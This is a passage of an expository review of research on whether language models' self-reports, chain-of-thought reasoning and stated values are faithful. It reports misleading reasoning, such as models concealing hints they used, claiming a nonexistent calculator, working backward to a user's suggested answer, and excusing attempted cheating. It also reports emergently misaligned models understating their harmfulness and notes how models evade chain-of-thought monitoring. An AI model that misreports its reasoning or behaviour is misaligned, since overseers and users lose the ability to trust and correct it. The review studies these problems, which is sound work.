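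The researchers first looked for the difference by ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working. The model has 64 layers, which process each token one after another. They removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and did the same starting from the last layer. After each removal, they checked how well the choices and reports still matched the intended weights. In the faithful checkpoint, the match changed five or six layers earlier, which suggests that this checkpoint stored the preferences earlier in the network.

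Atkinson and colleagues think this matters because the model's existing mechanism for putting information into words operates at a certain depth in the network. Information that enters after that point can still affect the choice between A and B, but it comes too late for the model to describe it.

The researchers tested this by controlling which layers could learn the preferences. A 14-billion-parameter model had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. When they froze early layers and trained only the later ones, the faithfulness of its reports was around zero or negative. This is better evidence than the ablations because the researchers themselves changed where the preferences were learned, and the accuracy of the reports changed with it.

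The delay is not universal. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low throughout. When the Qwen model could write out its reasoning before reporting, faithfulness was comparatively high from early on and did not collapse as it did without the reasoning. This was a single run, but the result would make sense if the model could use the extra text to imagine some choices and work out the weights from them. In that case, a model that cannot read its preferences directly could still infer them by self-simulation.

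### Do deciding and reporting use the same parts?

Preferences stored in the right place could affect both the choices and the reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small adapters. The adapters in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was built on checkpoint 1000 and the other on checkpoint 3000. All the adapters chose well, but only those on checkpoint 3000 reported faithfully.

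The researchers compared them using attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. They turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength in steps. At each step, they calculated how much a slight change in each part's output would affect the answer. Adding up these effects gives every part a score, without the need to remove the parts one by one. They did this once for choices and once for reports, and compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity:

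cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² · √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

If three parts score (3, 1, 0) for deciding and (1, 3, 0) for reporting, the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. If the reporting scores are (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity is 0.1, because the two tasks depend mostly on different parts.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, deciding and reporting both depended most on parts at layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but deciding depended most on layer 49, where the information would come too late for the report.

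Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched parts on and off directly. They left on only the parts of the small adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The difference in overlap could come from longer training rather than from faithfulness, because every faithful adapter used checkpoint 3000 and every unfaithful one used checkpoint 1000. The researchers partly check this in an appendix by comparing 100 characters within checkpoint 1000, which described some characters much better than others. Overlap and faithfulness were still correlated there, but only at 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

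The method also can't show whether an individual model is faithful, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some faithful adapters had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected to its decisions.

### Inference during training

Even if a model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, that preference may have come from an inference. Hiding the choices from the context window prevents the model from inferring a preference from them during the conversation, but it processed thousands of choices during fine-tuning. It could have inferred "Samsa hates noise" then and used that conclusion later. Bem's man might likewise have concluded years ago that he likes brown bread, and now remember it.

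The account of training in the work of Marks and colleagues makes this plausible. If an assistant can play many characters, each training example is evidence about which one it should play. Suppose a risk-taking character would choose a given gamble with probability 0.9 and an ordinary one with probability 0.5, and that the risk-taker starts with a probability of 0.01. After ten gambles in a row, the odds in its favor are

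(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 3.6

which is a probability of about 78%. Fine-tuning doesn't explicitly calculate this, but it adjusts the weights to make the observed choices more likely, and strengthening a risk-taking character makes all the risky choices more likely at once. An outsider who read the training data could draw the same conclusion from it. On this reading, the self-inference has already taken place by the time anyone asks a question.

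In these experiments, however, a formula made the choices in the training data, and the model learned to imitate them. Its reports could be based on what it saw in training or on the process that now makes its choices. Where its current choices differ from the training examples, the reports should match the examples in the first case and the current choices in the second.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different kind of self-report. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if, for example, a hint were removed from a question. The correct answers in the training data described the original model, but the training slightly changed its behavior. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.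 If the model had just been repeating what it memorized in training, its explanations would have matched the old behavior instead.

This happened only when the training also kept the model's behavior close to the original. Without that restriction, the explanations matched the old behavior better. The questions also contained the whole input, so the model could have simulated its reply to each one. Samsa's weights summarize many choices and would be much harder to simulate. Guo and colleagues show that a trained self-report can stay accurate as the model changes, but they don't show this for reports of general preferences.

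Reports can also be accurate without depending on the state they describe, even after training on self-reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report a single number from their own activations. The models became accurate, but when the researchers overwrote that number, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for numbers from later layers. The models had apparently learned to work out the usual value from other clues. Training them on overwritten values largely fixed this. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on correct weights, never on overwritten ones, so the rise from 0.54 to 0.74 doesn't by itself show that the reports came to depend more on the state they describe.

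The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found is evidence against one version of the stored-description theory. If fine-tuning had stored a rule for choosing and an unconnected list of weights to report, there would be little reason for both to depend on the same parts of the model. Separate storage may be what happens in a correct confabulator, but it fits the faithful models less well as a group. The result doesn't rule out two separate records that happen to lie close together, and an average similarity of 0.34 is far from complete overlap.

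It also does not rule out inference during training. Fine-tuning may have extracted "Samsa hates noise" from the examples and stored it where it could shape both the model's choices and its reports. The stored description would then be the preference, and changing it would change both. Such a report would be grounded but would not meet the stricter, second-order standard of Singh and colleagues.

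In practice, whether a model's report still depends on its preference matters more than whether the report originally came from an inference. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out that a memorized self-description may fail in situations unlike those in training.

### From Gregor Samsa to the model itself

Samsa is a character, so when the model reports that Samsa hates noise, it may be doing what it does when it reports that Macbeth is ambitious, which requires no knowledge of itself. The experiments also make reporting unusually easy, because the prompt names the character and lists the five attributes that matter, and the true answer is a simple sum. A model has no such list for its own goals. Unlike with Samsa, it has also been trained extensively in how an assistant should describe itself.

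In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) adds that training never shows a model its own internal states, so it can learn about them only indirectly. He classes the attribute weights as facts about observable behavior because an outsider can estimate them from the model's choices. The weights are still a reasonable stand-in for a preference, but accurate reports of them don't show that a model has access to how it computes its decisions.

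Studies of emergent misalignment bring the question closer to the model's own character. In this phenomenon, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' harmfulness, using the worst of ten replies to each prompt, and asked the models to rate themselves. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

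| Stage | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behavior, even though the conversation contained no examples of it. But after the corrective trivia training, the models rated themselves nearly harmless while still often giving harmful replies. Most of the gap between self-ratings and behavior came from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on their self-ratings would have thought the problem was almost solved.

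Inference during training could explain why the ratings rise at all. A model that has learned to play a malicious assistant will describe itself as one, because that is how such a character would answer. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, point out that this requires no access to internal states. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, yet they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively.

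The model trained on insecure code also had trouble recognizing its own harmful replies. When shown one of its replies next to an alternative, it recognized its harmless replies 97% of the time but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time. In a preliminary analysis of all the models' activations, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were almost unrelated, so one could change without the other.

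Bozoukov and colleagues had found that a closely related Qwen model, also trained on insecure code, usually described its code as insecure. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different questions and different versions of Qwen. But together they suggest that a model can correctly describe the specific behavior it learned and still be wrong about the kind of assistant it has become.

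## Are a model's reasons an account of how it decided or a story told afterwards?

Even a model that reports its preferences correctly may be wrong about how it made a particular decision. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends a refrigerator and, when the customer asks why, answers, "It was the cheapest one that fits your kitchen." The assistant wrote this explanation after making the recommendation, so the explanation can't have influenced it.

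Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If the assistant first writes "The kitchen is narrow, so only two models fit" and then recommends one of the two, that sentence is in the context window when the model chooses. The sentence may describe the decision, but it may also have helped cause it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. To find out how, they broke its activations into features, which are patterns that stand for recognizable concepts, and traced which features strengthened which others.

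Claude had worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught at school, not the one the researchers found by tracing. The tracing captures only a fraction of what a model computes, so it could have missed something. But the researchers also tested the memorized table by interfering with it. Claude uses the same feature for 6 plus 9 to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus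 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude's explanation resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected from people, because it is the one an observer would have given. Someone who knew nothing about Claude would also describe carrying the one if asked how to add 36 and 59. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help. The two abilities developed separately, so the explanation need not match the method. However, "How did you get that?" can also be a request to justify the answer, and carrying the one does justify it.

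An explanation given on request can also be right. The same researchers described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never used that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before Claude answered. Preeclampsia was a reason for the answer, because when the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder instead.

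But a doctor reading the same description would have given the same explanation. Claude may have explained both answers as a person would, which made it right about preeclampsia and wrong about addition because its computation happened to resemble a person's only in the first case.

The explanations a model gives on request are especially hard to rely on when it has done something wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their behavior after they had tried to cheat on a task. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed, which AISI notes may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A model can reread the transcript to see what it did, but the transcript may not show whether it believed at the time that the action was allowed. It could have thought of that justification only when asked, just as models sometimes justify a swapped-in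 choice that they never made.

### Reasoning as part of the computation

Written reasoning can affect an answer because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. A model with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it produces a token. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, each token can build on the ones before it, and the limit grows to about 60 × 500 = 30,000 layers' worth. For a hard enough problem, the model has to use the text as a kind of working memory, and anyone can read what it stores there.

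*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety because developers can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solved math problems and found that its written reasoning only sometimes matched its computation. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and it did compute this step. Another problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but Claude can't easily compute that cosine. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude divided 4 by 5, wrote that the cosine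 was about 0.8, and then multiplied by 5 to arrive at 4.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the number the user suggested. Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested number in the cosine problem and always arrived at the correct answer in the square root problem, although both chains of thought look like ordinary calculation.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers had long suspected that models' written reasoning could be misleading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. The model often gave the same answer anyway, which suggests that the answer didn't depend on the missing or incorrect steps. But the model may also have noticed an inserted error and corrected it without saying so, in which case it was using the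 reasoning.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Similarly, people asked about the identical stockings never mentioned where the stockings were on the table.

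In a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic extended this to models trained to reason at length. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

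Any exact figure for how often models disclose using a hint needs a correction, because models also change their answers at random. In a made-up example, suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 out of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 30. If it would have switched to the same answer on 5 questions without the hint, the hint caused only about 25 of the switches. The disclosure rate is then about 10/25, or 40%, instead of 10/30, or 33%. This assumes that all 10 mentions were in cases where the hint caused the switch.

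The same behavior appears in a more recent example from *CRoS* (2026), which compares seven models trained in different ways on a question about a number sequence. All seven gave the correct answer, 1, without a hint and switched to 0 when a hint pointed to it. Most then wrote an argument for 0 that didn't mention the hint. Two acknowledged it, and both had received training intended to make their answers depend more on their reasoning. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common either behavior is.

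Mentioning a hint is also weak evidence that a model has reported its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out that a model can note that the user likes some option, then argue for that option as though on its merits. Earlier studies would usually have counted this as honest. This study tested 15 models and asked whether the reasoning states an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. One model judged this from the reasoning alone, so the final answer couldn't influence its judgment. The stricter standard is better for checking reasons because it requires a claim about the decision, such as "I will answer X because the user wants it", rather than just a fact about the conversation, such as "the user mentioned X".

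The simplest explanation for these omissions is that ordinary training does little to discourage them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that chain-of-thought training scores the answer, not whether the reasoning describes how the model reached it. Reasoning that helps the model get the right answer earns a reward even if it leaves out much of what influenced the model.

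### Answers that come before the reasoning

Sometimes a model seems to have an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before the chain of thought. The probe worked on some reasoning tasks. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found changed the model's answer far more than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, so the direction influences the answer as well as predicting it.

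Mirtaheri and Belkin found something similar for hints in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). Before a model had written a word, their probes could predict whether it would use a hint as well as another language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better.

The reasoning may still matter despite these results. A model may lean toward an answer at first and abandon it if the reasoning goes against it, as people do when they check a hunch. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the final answer 80% of the time before the model starts reasoning. The reasoning could still have decided the other 20%, and it could have kept the model from switching answers in some of the 80%. But when the model is already nearly certain, its reasoning is closer to an explanation given on request, except that it comes before the answer.

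### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning should be most informative when a model can't get the answer without it. Researchers have tested this with complex hints, which hide the answer in a small problem. For example, a hint might give the number of the correct option as the remainder when 7 × 9 + 4 is divided by 4. That is 67 divided by 4, which leaves 3, so the hinted answer is the third option. A model that can't solve this without writing out the steps has to do so in its reasoning, where a reader can see that it used the hint.

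*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated this experiment on eleven models and added four more kinds of hidden hint. The researchers measured how much each model needed written reasoning to work out each kind of hint. That need varied with the model as well as the problem. Most models could solve the deductive puzzles without written reasoning, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the open model OLMo3-32B relied heavily on it for the harder ones.

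The models rarely followed a hint without mentioning it, even when they could have worked it out silently. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that later training may have made writing out such steps a habit. Models in the other studies kept quiet about simple hints, probably because those hints stated the answer and left no steps to write down. The hidden hints in this experiment had to be worked out, and models usually show their work. The models here also weren't told to hide anything.

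This is a good defense of chains of thought, but it doesn't apply to explanations given on request, because a model never needs an explanation to produce an answer it has already given. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports the defense on practical grounds. It reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

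The defense gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, links this ability to a basic measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token of a text with *n* tokens. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. One plausible reason is that people often skip steps when they write, so a model has to work out those steps internally to predict what comes next.

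Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum user draganover (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. With 60 layers and four passes, it could perform 240 consecutive layers of computation without writing anything.

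OpenAI also measured how well models can control the content of their reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models can now solve harder problems without visible reasoning.

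The same written reasoning can be strong evidence of how one model decided and weak evidence of how its successor did. If a model recommending a refrigerator needs to write down that only two fit the kitchen, that sentence probably contributed to its recommendation. A later model might not need to write this down but do so out of habit. The sentence would still be true, but it would no longer show that the model had based its decision on that fact.

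Training might partly reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

*I* = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* is entropy. If a reader is undecided between yes and no, and the reasoning makes one answer 90% likely, the entropy falls from about 0.69 to about 0.33, so the reasoning has provided about 0.37 nats of information. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and it helped in every case. In other models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

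However, mutual information doesn't measure whether the stated reasons are true. A chain of thought consisting only of "I will answer yes" is highly informative about the answer but contains no reason. A made-up argument for yes could be just as informative.

### Which reason made the difference?

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. If the assistant says it recommended a refrigerator because of the price, this may be true even if the refrigerator's position at the top of the list also influenced the choice. People leave out minor influences too, and an explanation that listed every influence would be useless. An explanation should be judged by whether the stated reason had a large effect on the decision.

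Suppose two assistants, A and B, each choose between two refrigerators, one of which is both cheaper and first on the list. Each adds up the advantages of that refrigerator to get a score *s*, and recommends it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). For A, the price adds 1.5 to the score and the position adds 0.5; for B, the price adds 0.2 and the position adds 1.8. Both explain their choice by saying "It's cheaper".

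| | Cheaper and listed first | Same price, listed first | Cheaper, no advantage from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A recommends it | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Assistant B recommends it | 88% | 86% | 55% |

Assistants A and B give the same recommendations and explanations in the original situation, but removing the price difference changes A's recommendations a lot and B's hardly at all. A's explanation is incomplete, while B's is misleading. An experimenter can discover this only by changing each possible reason separately and repeating the choice many times.

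Even this can fail when one reason would have been enough without the other. If a refrigerator is the cheapest and also the only one that fits, raising its price may not change the recommendation even if the price mattered, so the experimenter also has to see what happens when all the refrigerators fit.

Changing the price can show that the price mattered, but not that the written reasoning played any part. To test the reasoning, the experimenter can keep the question the same and edit the chain of thought, for example from "only two models fit" to "only the larger model fits". If the recommendation changes to match, the model was using the sentence. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the sentence or noticed that it was wrong, so it helps to edit facts that the model can't easily check.

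An experimenter with access to the model's activations can go further and suppress the concept that the model gives as its reason, as Anthropic's researchers did with preeclampsia. Finding the concept in the activations isn't enough to show that it drove the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares how well the concepts in a model's reasoning match those in its activations with how strongly intervening on them affects its answer. In Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, an above-median match came with an above-median effect in only 52–56% of cases on three sets of questions. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. A concept's presence in this model was therefore very weak evidence that it drove the answer, though the link might be stronger in a larger model.

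When someone asks a model to explain a decision it has already made, editing the explanation can't affect that decision. The experimenter has to change how the model decides and check whether its explanation changes too. Lindsey requires this grounding of any introspective report. Claude, for example, adds by estimating the sum and looking up the last digit, but usually says that it carries the one. If researchers could make Claude carry the one, its usual explanation would become true. To show that the explanation was grounded, Claude would also have to give a different explanation when it went back to its original method.

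## How far should a model's stated values be trusted?

Most people who rely on a model's self-reports can't edit its reasoning or change how it decides. A company choosing an assistant mostly wants to know whether a model that claims to value honesty will behave honestly. It may not matter to the company whether the claim comes from introspection, self-inference or a stored self-description, as long as it predicts what the model does. But stated values predict some kinds of behavior very well and others hardly at all.

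### Advice and effort

The strongest evidence for trusting stated preferences comes from AISI. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) presented five models with all 2,556 pairs of 72 potential donation recipients and asked which recipient in each pair they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' preferences and their advice produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about recipients they liked less.

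Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the first two, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, preferences had no detectable effect, though there were too few trials to detect a small one.

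Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more thoroughly. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were so consistent that a ranking based on some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt said the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes. In 51.2% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance, the judges preferred the entry written for the outcome its writer ranked higher. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result in 76.8% of cases. The models could evidently do better work, but offering them an outcome they preferred did not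 lead them to do it.

*Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence may be easier to shift than essay quality, or the results may differ because of the models tested.

The near-perfect match for donation advice is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. A model that picks one of two charities uses its preference without describing it. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to describe the pattern in its choices, for example by saying that it favors medical charities.

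Even a correct description of a model's values could be generic. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, and all 20 had similar preferences. A model that knew only what AI models tend to choose could therefore describe its own preferences fairly well.

### Fourteenth or first

Results are worse when researchers ask about values in general and then look at choices in detailed situations. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, two at a time, and ranked the values from the answers. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas where the two possible actions served different values. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked some medical results, but exposing it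 would halt trials that are helping dying patients. The researchers made a second ranking from the models' choices, counting each choice as a win for the values behind it.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of value *i*, and *n* is the number of values. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. That 13-place difference alone lowers the correlation by 6 × 169 / (16 × 255), or about 0.25. Across all 16 values, the correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the models' stated values were probably unrelated to their choices rather than opposed to them.

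The choices were hypothetical, since the models only said which action they would take, but they did predict scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those whose choices put more weight on privacy scored better (ρ = 0.51), and those whose choices put more weight on care scored worse (ρ = −0.48). Chiu and colleagues measured stated values in only two models, so they could not check whether stated values would have predicted HarmBench scores too.

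Part of the gap between stated values and choices comes from how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on the same values and dilemmas, but also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When comparing values in the abstract, models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. If a model has no settled view on creativity versus adaptability, forcing it to choose adds noise to its ranking. When the researchers let models abstain from the abstract comparisons and used only the clear answers to rank values, the correlation between stated values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they let models abstain from the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to form a meaningful ranking.

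A model's stated values may also fail to match its choices because the general question and the specific scenario ask about different things. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in 80% of phrasings and follows it in 40% of scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. It averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one of the general questions was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario told the model to be Peter and pick between Veronica and Flora. A model can consistently believe that people care more about looks than money and still have Peter choose the richer woman.

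Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoided this problem by asking for numbers that the models' decisions should follow. The models decided whether patients had a condition such as diabetes, and could also defer the decision. Separately, they estimated the probability *p* that each patient was ill, and said how bad they considered a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. If these costs are *c*ₐ, *c*ₘ and *c*_d, a consistent model picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

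- diagnose the condition: (1 − *p*) × *c*ₐ
- rule it out: *p* × *c*ₘ
- defer: *c*_d

Suppose a model puts the chance of diabetes at 20%, and claims that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm and a deferral half as bad. The expected costs are 0.8, 2 and 0.5, so it should defer. If it keeps ruling diabetes out in such cases, it is acting as though a missed case were perhaps only twice as bad, which would bring the cost of ruling it out down to 0.4. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in all four models they tested. They also estimated the costs that best explained each model's choices:

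| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated | Decisions that fit the costs estimated from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The estimated costs have an advantage because they come from the same decisions they are supposed to explain. This might explain the small gap for Llama, but the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is hard to dismiss.

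### Where developers rely on self-reports

Developers rely on self-reports most openly in welfare assessments, which look for signs that a model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with automated interviews, had the model rate its own sentiment, and concluded that it sees its circumstances mildly positively, much like other recent models. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined interviews with probes for signs of emotion in the model's activations. The probes are useful because they don't depend on what the model says.

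Eleos AI Research, an outside organization, also assessed Mythos Preview, mainly by interviewing it, and found it much less suggestible about its welfare than Claude Opus 4 had been. The interviewers' questions are therefore less likely to have produced its answers, but the answers could still be false, because a model reciting a stored self-description would be just as hard to sway. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* raises this concern about another Claude model, arguing that it seems to have "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". Anthropic had expressed doubts about that model's answers too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which tested both what models say about their welfare and what they do, also treats the assumption that models are inclined to report accurately as contested.

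Some models now express these doubts themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's finding that, 97% of the time, Claude Opus 5 says its self-reports are unreliable because it can't introspect. If it can't introspect, it could not have learned this by introspecting. It probably learned it in training, so the claim needs as much checking as a more confident one would.

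Safety researchers also ask models directly about their goals. Chiu and colleagues built their dilemmas from an existing set of 1,040 two-option questions, one of which asks whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. An alignment assessment by Anthropic has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Claude may well find mistakes in the assessment, as any careful reader might, but its agreement adds little evidence that it has the values the assessment describes.

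In work published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation didn't lower the reward for the answer itself. OpenAI presented this as a proof of concept. A model can write a good confession without introspecting, because it can reread its answer and compare it with the instructions.

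### When inference is good enough

Confessions show that a model's report can be useful even when the model inferred it from its own behavior. An inference from good evidence can be right, and the costs that Yamin and colleagues estimated are an inference of this kind. An assistant that could search its past conversations could similarly infer that it rarely pressures customers, and truthfully say so. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model with access to its own behavioral record could describe itself accurately without an introspective mechanism. Its developer has the same record and would gain little by asking the model, but a customer who can't see the record would gain more.

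Most assistants have only the current conversation as evidence of how they behave, and it may be unrepresentative. An assistant that has honestly answered ten easy questions has no evidence of whether it would stay honest if that meant losing a sale. Someone may also have falsified the record by writing part of the assistant's response for it (a prefill).

When the record of a model's behavior is uninformative, the model can base its answers on how assistants generally behave. This works only if the model is typical. If 95 out of 100 models would refuse to help with insider trading, "I would refuse" is true for those 95. The other five, which a developer most needs to find, may give the same answer.

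Models' errors about their own behavior also tend to be flattering, so a denial is much weaker evidence than an admission. In Blandfort and Pawar's tool misuse evaluation, for example, models understated their own misuse rate by 42 percentage points on average.

To take made-up numbers, suppose that 10% of models would deceive users in some situation. If asked, 97% of these would deny it, and so would 99% of the others. After a denial, the probability that a model would deceive users is

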